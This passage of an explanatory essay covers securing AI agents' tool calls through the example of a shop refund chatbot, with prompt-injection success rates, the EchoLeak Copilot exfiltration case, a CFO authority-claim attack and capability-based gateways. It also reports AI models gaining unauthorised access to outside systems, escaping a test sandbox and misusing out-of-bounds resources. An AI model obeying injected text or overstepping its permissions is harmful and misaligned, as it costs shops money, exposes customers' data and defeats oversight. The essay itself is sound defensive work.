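The tracker's test may differ from the one in Anthropic's card, so the gap between 2.0% and 2.3% means little. But the gap between 2% and 94% means that a shop that switched to a cheaper model could lose most of its protection without changing its own code. A gateway would still block the same refunds after the switch.

Newer models have continued to do well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which came out in September, reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 in every injection test reported, although it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. A shop might well choose a cheaper model, such as Anthropic's Haiku 5.5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's best models against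 adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. It did worse than Anthropic's larger models on a Gray Swan benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface, which the shop's chatbot never does.

According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection. If these are the shares of attacks that failed, nearly three in every hundred indirect attacks succeeded. The lower score matters more to the shop because its chatbot reads reviews by strangers. That score can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's figures because the tests are different.

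### What an attacker gains by trying again

An attacker can make more than fifteen attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test in which strong attacks broke through Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts, and 63% within a hundred.

Retrying also helps an attacker less than the success rate for a single attempt would suggest. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)^100, or more than 99%, well above the measured 63%. The most likely explanation is that some test situations were much harder to attack than others, so attacks that had failed repeatedly were likely to fail again. A developer therefore can't calculate the risk from many attempts using the risk from one, and has to measure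 it.

A model's resistance to attack also depends on its task. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed all 200 times. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. Anthropic's extra safeguards reduced the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. VentureBeat also reported that an automated attacker that adapted its attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single tries in a coding environment. In Gray Swan's benchmark, only 0.5% of single attempts against that model succeeded. The settings differ, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

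*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that "no model came out clean" in a public competition where 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models.

At the shop, a customer can keep typing new messages, and a malicious reviewer gets another attempt each time a customer asks about the kettle, without writing anything new. The shop could limit the number of messages and remove suspicious reviews. It could also watch for failed tool calls, which David C recommends because an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works. A gateway also helps, since each refusal leaves a record that somebody can investigate.

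Whether a small chance of a successful attack is acceptable depends on what the call does. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2% chance of getting a £900 refund each time she asks, and the model is the only safeguard. Each request is worth £1.80 to her on average, and she can make as many as the shop allows. The shop might get some of the money back through the payment provider, but it can't recall an e-mail containing a customer's address. Fetching the wrong help page does almost no harm. The premise about lasting harm is therefore true of the refund and e-mail tools, but it hardly applies to a chatbot that can only fetch the shop's own help pages.

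### Permissions written into the prompt

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026), published in May, tested whether a very explicit instruction is enough to keep a model from using tools it has no permission to use. Uppala assembled 507 tools modelled on real services, such as the payment company Stripe and the messaging service Slack, and sorted them into fields such as payments, messaging and analytics. Each simulated agent had permission to use the tools in only one field.

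He then wrote 200 tasks designed to get the agent to use a tool from another field. A quarter named the forbidden operation, and a quarter only implied it. In another quarter, the user claimed the authority to override the rules, and in the rest, an innocent request came before the forbidden one. The model could see between 71 and 182 tools at a time.

Uppala ran every task under three conditions. In the first, the model received the tools from both fields and no guidance. In the second, it received the same tools and a system message that listed the permitted ones by name and forbade all others, however the user framed the task. In the third, a proxy (a program between the agent and the tools) removed the forbidden tools from the list before the model received it. The table shows the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

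| Model | No guidance | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |

The list in the prompt helped Llama a great deal and Qwen only a little. Claims of authority worked especially well on Haiku, which chose a forbidden tool in 96% of those tasks without guidance and in 22% with the list. In one such task, a user told an analytics agent that he was the chief financial officer and asked for an urgent $5,000 refund. Haiku chose Stripe's refund tool, which the analytics agent was not allowed to use.

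The proxy's 0% follows from its design and would have been the same for any model, because a model can't select a tool that isn't on the list. A model might still name a forbidden tool if it makes up the name or reads it in an attacker's text, so the proxy checks permission again when the call arrives. In a test on one machine, the proxy took about 1.5 milliseconds to return the list of tools, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to reply.

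The main finding is the failure rates under the written list, though they probably overstate how badly a current chatbot would do. Uppala's software forced the model to choose a tool every time, so it could not decline. The models were small or have since been superseded, and he tried only one wording of the prompt. Three models are also too few to establish his conclusion that a model's general ability doesn't predict whether it will obey the list. The experiment still shows that a model given an unambiguous list of permitted tools can choose one that isn't on it.

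A proxy like this would protect the shop less than the zeros suggest. It controls which tools the model may use, but a customer-service chatbot must have access to the refund tool, so the model could still call it to refund £900 on a £30 kettle. Uppala also lists attacks that the proxy doesn't cover, including a stolen key for signing agents' identities and malicious text in the tool descriptions.

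### Bad calls without an attacker

The shop would need checks even if all its customers and reviewers were honest. If a customer asks for a refund on "my last order" without giving an order number, the model may invent a plausible one. It may also turn 4417 into 4471, or refund the price of two kettles when only one arrived broken. All of these calls fit the tool's schema. The gateway's permission check catches only the mistakes that break the shop's policy. It would block a refund on another customer's order, but if order 4471 was the same customer's toaster, for which she had also paid £30, the refund would go through.

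Models also call tools when they shouldn't call any. In a second experiment, Uppala let the models decline and gave them 100 requests that they couldn't satisfy with their permitted tools. With the list in the prompt, Llama called a tool anyway for 87% of the requests, Qwen for 65% and Haiku for 1%. The proxy reduced the rate to 71% for Llama and 14% for Qwen, and left Haiku's at 1%. If a customer asks the shop's chatbot to change a delivery address, which it has no tool for, a weak model might issue a refund instead of telling her that it can't help.

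More capable agents have made larger mistakes of this kind. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* recounts OpenAI's disclosure that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

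### Better models, gullible staff and buggy code

The most serious objection is that models are improving so fast that this distrust will soon be out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. Models are also getting better at staying within their limits when nobody is attacking them. In November 2026, Anthropic published Siren, a test in which six Claude models performed routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful resources just outside the permitted area. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), Mythos 5 misused those resources in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the newest models in 0.6% to 1.6%.

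This is real progress, and a model that resists manipulation helps the shop most where code can't judge a call. A gateway can compare a refund with the price paid, but it can't easily detect when a polite e-mail to a customer is misleading. Such a model also makes fewer bad calls on behalf of honest customers, so fewer of them get a confusing refusal.

But if the 129 scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Engineers accept small failure rates in hard drives because drives fail more or less at random, but an attacker looks for the rare inputs that make a model fail, including situations the test left out, and can reuse any that work. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder, and Exame reports that Anthropic tells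 customers in its documentation for managed agents that the model's behaviour is not a security control.

Another objection is that a confident caller who claims to be the chief financial officer can fool both Claude Haiku 4.5 and a human shop assistant, yet shops still let their assistants issue refunds. But shops usually limit how much an assistant can refund without a manager, for much the same reason that Anderson's bank-style rule requires two managers to authorise a very large transaction. The comparison therefore supports limiting the model too. A model may need stricter limits, because an attacker can try the same trick on it thousands of times at almost no cost. A chatbot normally starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so it would not become suspicious, as a shop assistant would, after hearing the story about the £900 refund five times in one morning.

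The code outside the model also has bugs, as the flaws in dispatch software in 2026 showed. A bug in the refund gateway could be worse than a weakness in the model, because anyone who found it could exploit it every time. Moving the decision into code doesn't make it correct, and a shop with a carelessly written gateway and a very resistant model might lose more money than one with a carefully written gateway and a less resistant model.

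Developers can check and repair code much more thoroughly than they can a model. The refund gateway receives only a customer's identity, an order number and an amount, so the wording of the customer's story or the kettle review can't affect its checks. If a developer finds that it skips the amount check for orders paid in euros, she can correct the line and add a test that fails if the bug comes back. The model's developers can train it to reject a particular lie about management approval, but they can't list all the other lies a customer might tell.

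## Whose authority a tool call carries

Code outside the model can check a permission only if its developers have decided whose permission counts. A refund call that reaches a shop's gateway can involve three parties with different rights. The shop holds the key to the payment provider and may refund any order. The customer in the chat is entitled to at most the £30 she paid. A stranger may have written a review that is now in the prompt, but is not entitled to any refund.

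### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Norm Hardy described this problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. He had come across it about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write any file in that directory.

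The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user to write the debugging output and authority from Tymshare to write the statistics, but no way to specify to the operating system which one it was using, which made it a confused deputy. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the extra permission. Programming the compiler to refuse the billing file by name wouldn't have fixed much, because the directory contained other sensitive files.

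The shop's chatbot acts for both the customer and the shop, whose server holds the payment key and a database account that can read every order. An order number in a tool call only identifies an order, and anyone can write "4418" whether or not they have a right to that order. If a customer gives a stranger's order number and the gateway passes it straight to the database under the shop's account, the database will return the stranger's name and address, because the shop is allowed to read them.

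Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a thing and grants permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and a user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it. Similarly, when a customer logs in, the shop's application can fetch her orders and show them to the model as order A and order B. The tools accept only those labels, which the application's code translates into real order numbers, so a call for "4418" would fail. *AgentCap* (2026) proposes capability-based authorisation for agents in general.

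However, capabilities solved the compiler's problem because a programmer could decide in advance which capability the compiler should use for the statistics and which for the debugging output. A language model makes that kind of choice while it runs, after reading text that strangers may have written. Even if it holds only capabilities that the customer is entitled to, it can still use the wrong one. This is one reason to take seriously David C's description of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

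### A service account, the customer's rights, or a grant for one task

The simplest way to connect the chatbot is through a service account, a login the application uses for every customer. The shop could instead run each call with the rights of the logged-in customer, as NVIDIA's golden rule requires, or narrow those rights further to what the current task needs. The table shows what an attacker who controls the model's output could reach while the chatbot helps the customer with the broken kettle. Each row applies if the gateway enforces nothing beyond the authority in the left-hand column.

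| Authority behind the call | Orders it can read | Refunds it can issue |
|---|---|---|
| Service account | Every customer's | Any amount on any order |
| The customer's own rights | All of hers | Up to the price of anything she bought |
| A grant for this task | Order 4417 | Up to £30 on order 4417 |

Service accounts are popular because they are easy to set up, and they work well enough unless somebody manipulates a call. Microsoft's *LLM Prompt Injection Considerations With Tool Use* (2024) warns that an attacker who can change the user's number in a call can then try one number after another and collect everyone's data. If each call carries the user's identity instead, the receiving service can refuse requests for other people's records.

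The refund gateway can't issue a refund using the customer's rights, because she has no account with the shop's payment provider. It has to use the shop's key, so, like Hardy's compiler, it holds powerful authority from one party while acting on a request from another. It avoids the compiler's mistake by checking in its own code what the customer is entitled to before it uses the key, and it refunds no more than that.

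### When the customer is the attacker

The golden rule works well against a dishonest customer. Even if she persuades the model to refund £900, the call runs with her rights, which allow a refund of at most £30 for a kettle she bought, the same amount she could get through the returns form on the website.

A customer's rights on the website come with conditions, and the developers need to build the same conditions into the chatbot's tools if a tool call is to carry only her authority. If the returns form requires a photograph of the damage and the refund tool doesn't, a customer whose kettle isn't damaged can get a refund through the chatbot that she couldn't get through the form.

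The rule also excludes some tools. NVIDIA applies it to a tool that runs Python code and concludes that the chatbot should run code only for a user who would be allowed to execute arbitrary commands on the machine where the code runs. No customer of the shop has that permission, so the rule excludes this tool for customers. It also excludes the original e-mail tool, because the shop would not publish a web form that sends any text to any address from its own e-mail account.

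### When a stranger wrote the text

Suppose the website has a button that e-mails an order to any address the customer types, so that she can send a receipt to her flatmate. The developers give the chatbot an e-mail tool with the same power. If the model follows an instruction in a review to e-mail the current customer's order history to the reviewer, the gateway will confirm that the customer is logged in, that the orders are hers and that she may send them to anyone, and then send the e-mail.

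The golden rule doesn't prevent this, because the reviewer wants exactly the access that the customer has. He couldn't read her orders himself, but the chatbot can read them for him using her rights. Those rights still limit the damage, since he gets one customer's orders instead of everybody's, but he can get more by waiting for another customer to ask about the kettle.

Web developers know a very similar attack as cross-site request forgery. A customer logs in to the shop, then visits a malicious website in another tab. That website makes her browser send a request to the shop, perhaps to e-mail an order to the attacker. The browser may attach the cookie that proves she is logged in, in which case the request correctly identifies her and looks genuine to the shop's server, even though she never asked for the e-mail.

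Under the golden rule, the model is like a browser that the user completely controls. A real browser is only partly under her control, because the websites she visits can also make it send requests. Assistants that work inside a browser can have the same weakness. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Manifold Security found Claude for Chrome would read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar in response to a click the user never made.

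Servers usually defend against request forgery by putting an unpredictable value in each of their forms and rejecting any request that lacks it. Another website can make the browser send a request but can't read the shop's page to learn the value, because the browser keeps pages from different sites apart. A language model has no such separation between the texts in its prompt. If the shop put a secret value there, the model could copy it as easily into a call prompted by text in a review as into one the customer wanted, so the value would show only that the model wrote the call.

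A tool call should therefore have no more authority than the logged-in user or any other person whose text the model has read. David C recommends a version of this from a discussion between Simon Willison, a software developer, and Baibhav Bista. They suggested that when a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant reading e-mails from outsiders could then use only the tools that those outsiders could use themselves.

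In the shop, a reviewer has no rights over other people's orders. Once a review enters the prompt, the chatbot could still discuss kettles and fetch help pages, but it would lose the order look-up, the refund tool and the e-mail tool. This would stop the reviewer from using those tools through the chatbot, but it would also block an honest customer who reads a review of a replacement kettle and then asks for a refund on the broken one in the same chat. The shop could start a fresh prompt for the refund, but it would have to leave out both the review and the model's summary of it, because the reviewer influenced the summary too.

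### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot had this problem in 2025. Copilot answers an employee's questions using the e-mails and files that the employee can already open, and more than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from public documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security built a working attack, which they called EchoLeak, and reported it privately to Microsoft.

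The attacker in this scenario has no account at the victim's company and can't ask Copilot questions; he can only send an employee an e-mail. When she later asks Copilot about something at work, it retrieves the attacker's message along with internal documents. Instructions in the message lead Copilot to put confidential details into its answer, in a form that makes her own software send them out of the company when it displays the answer. She doesn't have to click anything or even open the e-mail.

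Copilot read only what the employee could read. Its access was correct by the golden rule's standard, and a permission check on each file would have approved it. The flaw was that an outsider's e-mail could direct how Copilot used the employee's access. Aim Security called this an "LLM scope violation". The public record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies the flaw as command injection, which describes how the attacker got in but not why he could then reach so much.

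Microsoft had installed a classifier to detect injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a restriction on which addresses the employee's software could contact. Aim Security got past all three. They inspected text or blocked particular routes for sending data out, but none reduced what Copilot could read once an outsider's message was in the prompt.

Reddy and Gujral point out that the attack would fail by design if Copilot never used e-mails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. They suggest using internal sources by default and including outside ones only when the user explicitly asks. This is close to the rule David C recommends and has the same drawback. An employee who wants to compare a supplier's offer with an internal budget needs both in one prompt, so each such request would expose her to the attack again. Reddy and Gujral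 did not test their proposals or reproduce the attack.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The same paper describes a related flaw, Shadowleak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when connected to a user's Gmail. The research service itself sent the outgoing request, so the victim's company might have found no trace of it in its own records.

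Microsoft has since focused more on limiting what a successful injection can do. Microsoft (2025) lists controls on data access, requests for the user's consent, and fixed rules that block known ways of getting data out. According to its Copilot documentation, Microsoft requires a person to start or approve privileged actions, such as sending an e-mail. By approving an action, the employee confirms that she wants her authority used, which a login alone can't establish.

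### Keeping identities and keys away from the model

Whichever arrangement the shop chooses, the gateway must identify the customer without relying on the model. In an example from Microsoft's 2024 article, an application searches a user's bank transactions. In the unsafe version, the prompt includes the user's number, 123, and the model copies it into the tool call along with the dates and search words. A user can then type that her number is 456, and the model may search somebody else's transactions.

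In the safe version, the application's code fills in the user's number, much as OpenAI suggests for order numbers. The code takes the number from the login session, which is the server's record of who is logged in. The model supplies only the dates and the search words, so a user can't change the search by claiming to be 456. Microsoft warns that this fixes only attacks that depend on switching the user's identity. In the shop, it would stop a customer from posing as another customer, but it would not stop the review that steals her own order history.

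Passwords and keys should stay in the gateway, as in NVIDIA's design, because anything the model reads may appear in what it writes. If the shop put the payment provider's key in the standing instructions, a customer might get the chatbot to output it. She could then use the key to contact the provider directly, bypassing all the shop's checks.

Keys can also reach the model by accident. An outside service may return an error message that repeats the request, including the key. NVIDIA tells developers to catch and rewrite such messages in the gateway, and to check every response for leaked keys and private information before returning it to the dispatcher. The shop's developers might easily forget to handle these error messages, because a successful look-up never produces one.

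### Tokens for one user and one service

A service outside the shop's own server needs some proof that a call is for a particular customer. Giving it her password would give it everything she can do, indefinitely. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one application act for a user at another, replaces the password with a token, a piece of data that stands for limited permission. An extension called token exchange lets an application swap one token for another that suits a particular service. If the shop's order database were a separate service, a look-up could work like this:

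1. The customer logs in, and an authorisation server (the service that issues tokens) gives the shop's application a token for her.
2. The model asks for a look-up. The application sends the customer's token to the authorisation server and requests one for the order service.
3. The authorisation server issues a new token that names the customer and records that the chatbot is acting for her. It can limit this token to reading orders and make it expire after a few minutes.
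4. The gateway sends the new token with the request, and the order service returns only that customer's orders.

The model receives the orders but neither token. If someone steals the new token from a log the next day, it will have expired. The order service can also record that the chatbot made the request on the customer's behalf, which would help the shop work out later whether she or the chatbot had looked something up.

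Muruaga (2026) observes in *Bounded Agents* that when one agent passes work to another, the token exchange standard can record the whole chain of delegation but doesn't make the permissions narrower at each step. It also can't express a rule that lets an agent read documents and send e-mail but forbids it to do both with the same confidential file, because each action is permitted on its own and the token doesn't record what the agent has already done.

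Each token should also work at only one service. This matters for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting applications to tools, because one application may use it to reach servers run by many companies. If the shop used the same token to connect the chatbot to a courier's server and a warehouse's server, the courier, or anyone who broke into its server, could use that token to give orders to the warehouse.

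To address this, the July 2026 version of the standard requires the application to say which server it wants a token for. Each server must check that a token was issued specifically for its own use (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the warehouse would refuse a token meant for the courier. This protection works only if the authorisation server can tie a token to a recipient, which some cannot do.

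It also depends on developers using authorisation, which Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes optional. According to Dantuluri and Sundi's *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), Zhou and colleagues surveyed 7,973 live MCP servers in 2026 and found that over 40% offered their tools with no authentication. The same survey tested 119 of the servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

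A valid token establishes only who the user is and what she has allowed. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for agent standards, compares the authorisation server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer. The MCP server still has to decide whether each call is acceptable, because a call prompted by a malicious review will also carry a valid token.

### How far a hijacked agent can reach

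*Delegation Without Trust*, published on 31 August 2026, proposes a standard for judging all of these arrangements. Its "untrusted-model property" must hold even when an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. The agent must be unable to exceed the authority that somebody explicitly delegated to it or to use a stolen credential outside the program that the credential belongs to, and it must leave a record of who was responsible.

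Dantuluri and Sundi examined MCP's authorisation rules and the default settings of three popular agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, read the relevant code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and assessed MCP from its specification. The frameworks met none of the eight requirements that the researchers had derived from their property, so a hijacked agent's calls outside its task would run. MCP met some, mainly because its tokens are short-lived and tied to one server.

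This criticism of the frameworks is weaker than it may sound. None of the three claims to be an authorisation system, as Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge, and a developer can add one. But a developer would be wrong to assume that a popular framework already includes authorisation checks.

An independent study reached a similar conclusion two months earlier. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex (another framework for agents) and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All of them let developers choose which tools an agent can use. By default, none checked whether a particular call, with its particular values, was allowed. (The "capability" in the title means access to a tool, not Hardy's kind of reference.)

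To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call that changed the account that receives a merchant's money. LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system, and the attacker's account replaced the merchant's. The call only had to name a real tool and have the right format. The study covers only public code, so Stripe's own servers may make further checks. Its only overlap with *Delegation Without Trust* is LangGraph, on which the two agree.

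Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker, a program that issues tokens to agents and checks every tool call. They were particularly interested in sub-agents, which receive part of a task from another agent. In the shop, the main chatbot might pass a return to a sub-agent that handles only returns. If it also passed on its own credentials, a hijacked returns agent could do everything the main chatbot could. With the broker, each agent can pass on only a narrower token than its own, and that token works only for the agent that receives it.

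They measured the difference in 2,000 randomly generated scenarios, in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take any of the 8,100 actions when it inherited the main agent's credentials, but only 1.5 on average when it had a token from the broker. Each check took about 2.6 microseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

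The gap between 1.5 and 8,100 comes mostly from the test setup. The researchers gave the sub-agents very small tasks in a large environment, and a larger environment would have widened the gap. They acknowledge this, and consider it more important that the reach under the broker depends on the task and not on the size of the system. That seems right, and it would also apply to the shop, where the returns agent's reach wouldn't grow if the shop gained another million customers.

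The evaluation did not use a live model, and the researchers have not released the broker's code or built the broker into any of the frameworks. They also work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles. The number of actions is a poor measure of harm because a single one, such as a refund, can be enough. A hijacked agent can also still misuse the actions its task requires.

### Deciding what the task is

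A narrow grant is only as safe as the process that sets its limits. If the model reads the conversation and decides which permissions the task needs, a malicious review can lead it to choose broader ones. Mellafe Zuvic calls this design circular and insists that no part of the policy should come from model output, even indirectly. In Muruaga's system, whoever starts the session declares its purpose in advance, and code outside the model blocks actions that don't fit that purpose.

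Muruaga tested this by inserting an attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results didn't depend on whether the attack could get a model to make the call. Checking calls against the declared purpose cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of attacks that manipulated data or actions from 90.5% to 12.1%. The attacks that still succeeded probably looked too much like the task itself. The system as a whole also made the agents less useful, lowering measured utility across 949 task-attack pairings by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

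The shop could get a declared purpose from its website without consulting the model. The customer opens her list of orders and presses "get help with this order" next to the kettle, and the application issues a ten-minute grant to read order 4417 and refund up to £30 on it. Text in a review can't trigger a grant because the application issues one only when the button is pressed. If she then mentions that her toaster is broken too, the chatbot has to send her back to the list to press the button next to that order, which is a fairly minor inconvenience for someone seeking a refund.

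## The gateway that checks each call

A grant to refund up to £30 on order 4417 protects the shop only if code checks every refund call against that grant before money moves. Two design principles from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, apply directly to tool calls. Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorised. *Saltzer and Schroeder Principles*, a short guide to the paper, calls it the core of access control today. Least privilege means giving each program and user only the permissions that their work requires.

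Developers trying to check every call can easily miss a route. The shop might have a background job that resends failed refunds, or a staff page that uses the same payment code. If either contacts the payment provider directly, the gateway's checks don't apply to it. The model must also have no way to change the checks or bypass them. For example, a general tool for sending web requests might let the model reach an internal refund service that accepts any request from the shop's network. Keeping the payment key only in the gateway closes most of these routes, because no other program can then pay a refund.

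### NVIDIA's rules for building a gateway

In its guidelines, NVIDIA advises developers to write web addresses and paths into the gateway's code wherever possible, so that the model can't choose where a request goes. They should also write the request in advance, as an audited template with as few blanks as possible. A request to the shop's payment provider might need a merchant account, a payment reference, a currency and an amount. The model has to supply only the order number and the amount, and the gateway can look up the rest.

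The gateway should then validate each value before putting it into the template. NVIDIA warns particularly about SQL fragments, comment characters in Python, and search queries that redirect to another site. The gateway should also validate responses. A courier's system should return one of a few delivery statuses, such as "delivered" or "delayed". If it returns a paragraph instead, the gateway can discard it, so any instructions in it never reach the prompt. This check doesn't work for reviews, because an honest review can contain almost any sentence.

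NVIDIA prefers allow lists and gateways that fail closed. If the developers forget to list something harmless, a customer will probably complain and they can add it. A gateway that fails closed also refuses refunds when the order database is down, so customers have to wait, but the shop doesn't pay refunds it can't check.

A single badly written comparison can make a check fail open. An early version of Mellafe Zuvic's gateway, ScopeGate, accepted NaN ("not a number"), a special value that programs use for undefined results, as a payment amount. Testing whether NaN is above a limit always returns false, so a rule that refuses amounts above the limit never refuses it. He found the mistake with a set of 48 hostile test calls, and ScopeGate now requires the amount to be a finite number within the permitted range.

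Gateways should also avoid lasting changes that the service doesn't need. NVIDIA's examples include creating or deleting a database table, writing an arbitrary file and leaving a process running. If the service needs such a change, a separate internal account should have permission to make it. NVIDIA also suggests giving the user a link to a pre-filled form. The shop's chatbot could offer the returns form with order 4417 and £30 entered, and the customer would check and submit it herself. This is slower than an automatic refund, but it prevents a bad model output from paying out money on its own.

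Finally, NVIDIA lists five things to log:

1. The text that triggered the action.
2. How the dispatcher turned that text into a call, and with which arguments.
3. The user's authorisation details, including how and when she logged in, what she may do and when her permission expires.
4. The request that the gateway sent to the outside service, and the result.
5. How the resulting text went back into the prompt.

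If the chatbot refunds a toaster instead of a kettle, staff can use these records to find out whether the model wrote the wrong order number or the dispatcher misread it. If they suspect an injection, the fifth item shows which text the model had just received.

### Hiding the reason for a refusal

NVIDIA also wants gateways to fail "gracefully and secretly". The gateway's reply to the dispatcher should not reveal which service it called or why the call failed. If the user lacked permission, the dispatcher should rebuild the model's text as though the attempt had never happened. For other failures, it should return a message without details. NVIDIA assumes that users will look for tools they aren't allowed to use, and wants to keep them from detecting that those tools exist.

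If the gateway answered "no such order" for an unused number and "this order belongs to somebody else" for a real one, an attacker could try thousands of numbers and work out which orders exist. Giving the same answer in both cases prevents this.

But secrecy also makes the chatbot worse for honest customers. If a refusal is left out of the conversation, the model gets no indication that the refund failed. It may repeat the call or tell the customer that her money is on its way. Developers will also find faults harder to trace unless they can read the real reason for the refusal in the log.

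Newer systems tend to return the reason for blocking a call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes one that also asks the model to try other tools or arguments. The reasons might help attackers too, so Mellafe Zuvic fed ScopeGate's reasons back to an attacking model for 40 rounds. The model made 29 unauthorised calls and ScopeGate refused them all. The test covered only one attacker with a small budget, but the result is plausible, since learning that an account isn't on the allow list doesn't help anyone add it. Reasons would help an attacker more against a filter that looks for suspicious phrases, because the attacker could reword the attack.

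Refusing without an explanation seems a poor choice for the shop. The chatbot can say "there is no such order on your account" whether or not the order exists. It can also tell a customer the maximum refund on her own order, which is information she already has. The full reason can go in the log.

### Three refund calls

The core of the refund gateway fits in a few lines:

```
refund(order_id, amount):              # the model supplies both values
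    on any error: refuse

    if order_id is not a whole number: refuse
    if amount is not a finite number:  refuse

    order = find_order(order_id)
    if order.customer != session.customer: refuse
    if not (0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded): refuse

    order.refunded = order.refunded + amount
    payment_provider.refund(order.payment_id, amount)
```

The customer's identity comes from her login session. Before paying a refund, the gateway must do the last check and record the refund as one indivisible step. Otherwise two identical calls that arrived together could both pass.

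Suppose a customer asks for her money back and the model calls `refund("my last order", "all of it")`. Neither value is a number, so the schema checks at the top reject the call. OpenAI's strict mode should prevent the model from writing such a call, but the gateway may also receive calls from models that aren't in strict mode.

Another customer types her neighbour's order number and claims that a £25 lamp never arrived. The model calls `refund(4418, 25)`. Both values have the right type, and order 4418 exists, so the call is schema-valid. It is still unauthorised, because the order belongs to somebody else. The gateway stops it by comparing the order's owner with the customer in the login session. No schema could catch this call, since the same call would be fine if the neighbour made it.

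Suppose the customer who bought the kettle asks whether it is easy to descale. A rival seller has posted a review containing an instruction for chatbots to refund the customer's latest order in full. The model reads the review, looks up her orders and calls `refund(4417, 30)`. The values are numbers, the order is hers, and she paid £30 and has not been refunded. The call therefore passes every check, and the gateway issues the refund.

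The gateway has still limited the damage. The money can only go back to the customer who paid, and a second identical call would fail because nothing remains to refund. But the shop has lost £30 on a working kettle, and it may lose more each time the review triggers a refund for another customer. A better check on the order number or amount wouldn't help, since the same call is correct when a kettle arrives broken. The gateway needs information about what the customer asked for.

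### Permissions for one task

Progent gives the gateway a separate policy for each task. A rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet certain conditions. Progent applies the "forbid" rules first, then the "allow" rules, and blocks any call that matches neither. In simplified notation, the policy for the question about descaling might contain a single rule:

```
allow read_page when page == "kettle"
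```

The refund call matches no rule, so Progent blocks it. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and the list of available tools, before it reads any outside text.

Some tasks need more permissions after they start. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an e-mail, so nobody can tell which tools the agent needs until it has read the e-mail. The policy-writing model may therefore propose changes during the task, possibly after reading an attacker's text. Progent compares each proposal with the current policy using an SMT solver, a program that can determine whether any call would satisfy one set of conditions but not another. If the new policy allows nothing that the old one blocked, it takes effect automatically. Any expansion needs approval from a person or a preset rule. In the AgentDojo tests, only 6% of updates needed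 this approval.

### Where an argument came from

Limiting the tools for each task doesn't stop an attacker who changes a value in a call to an allowed tool. In the kettle example, the customer wanted the chatbot to send an e-mail, but the review supplied a false warranty address. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

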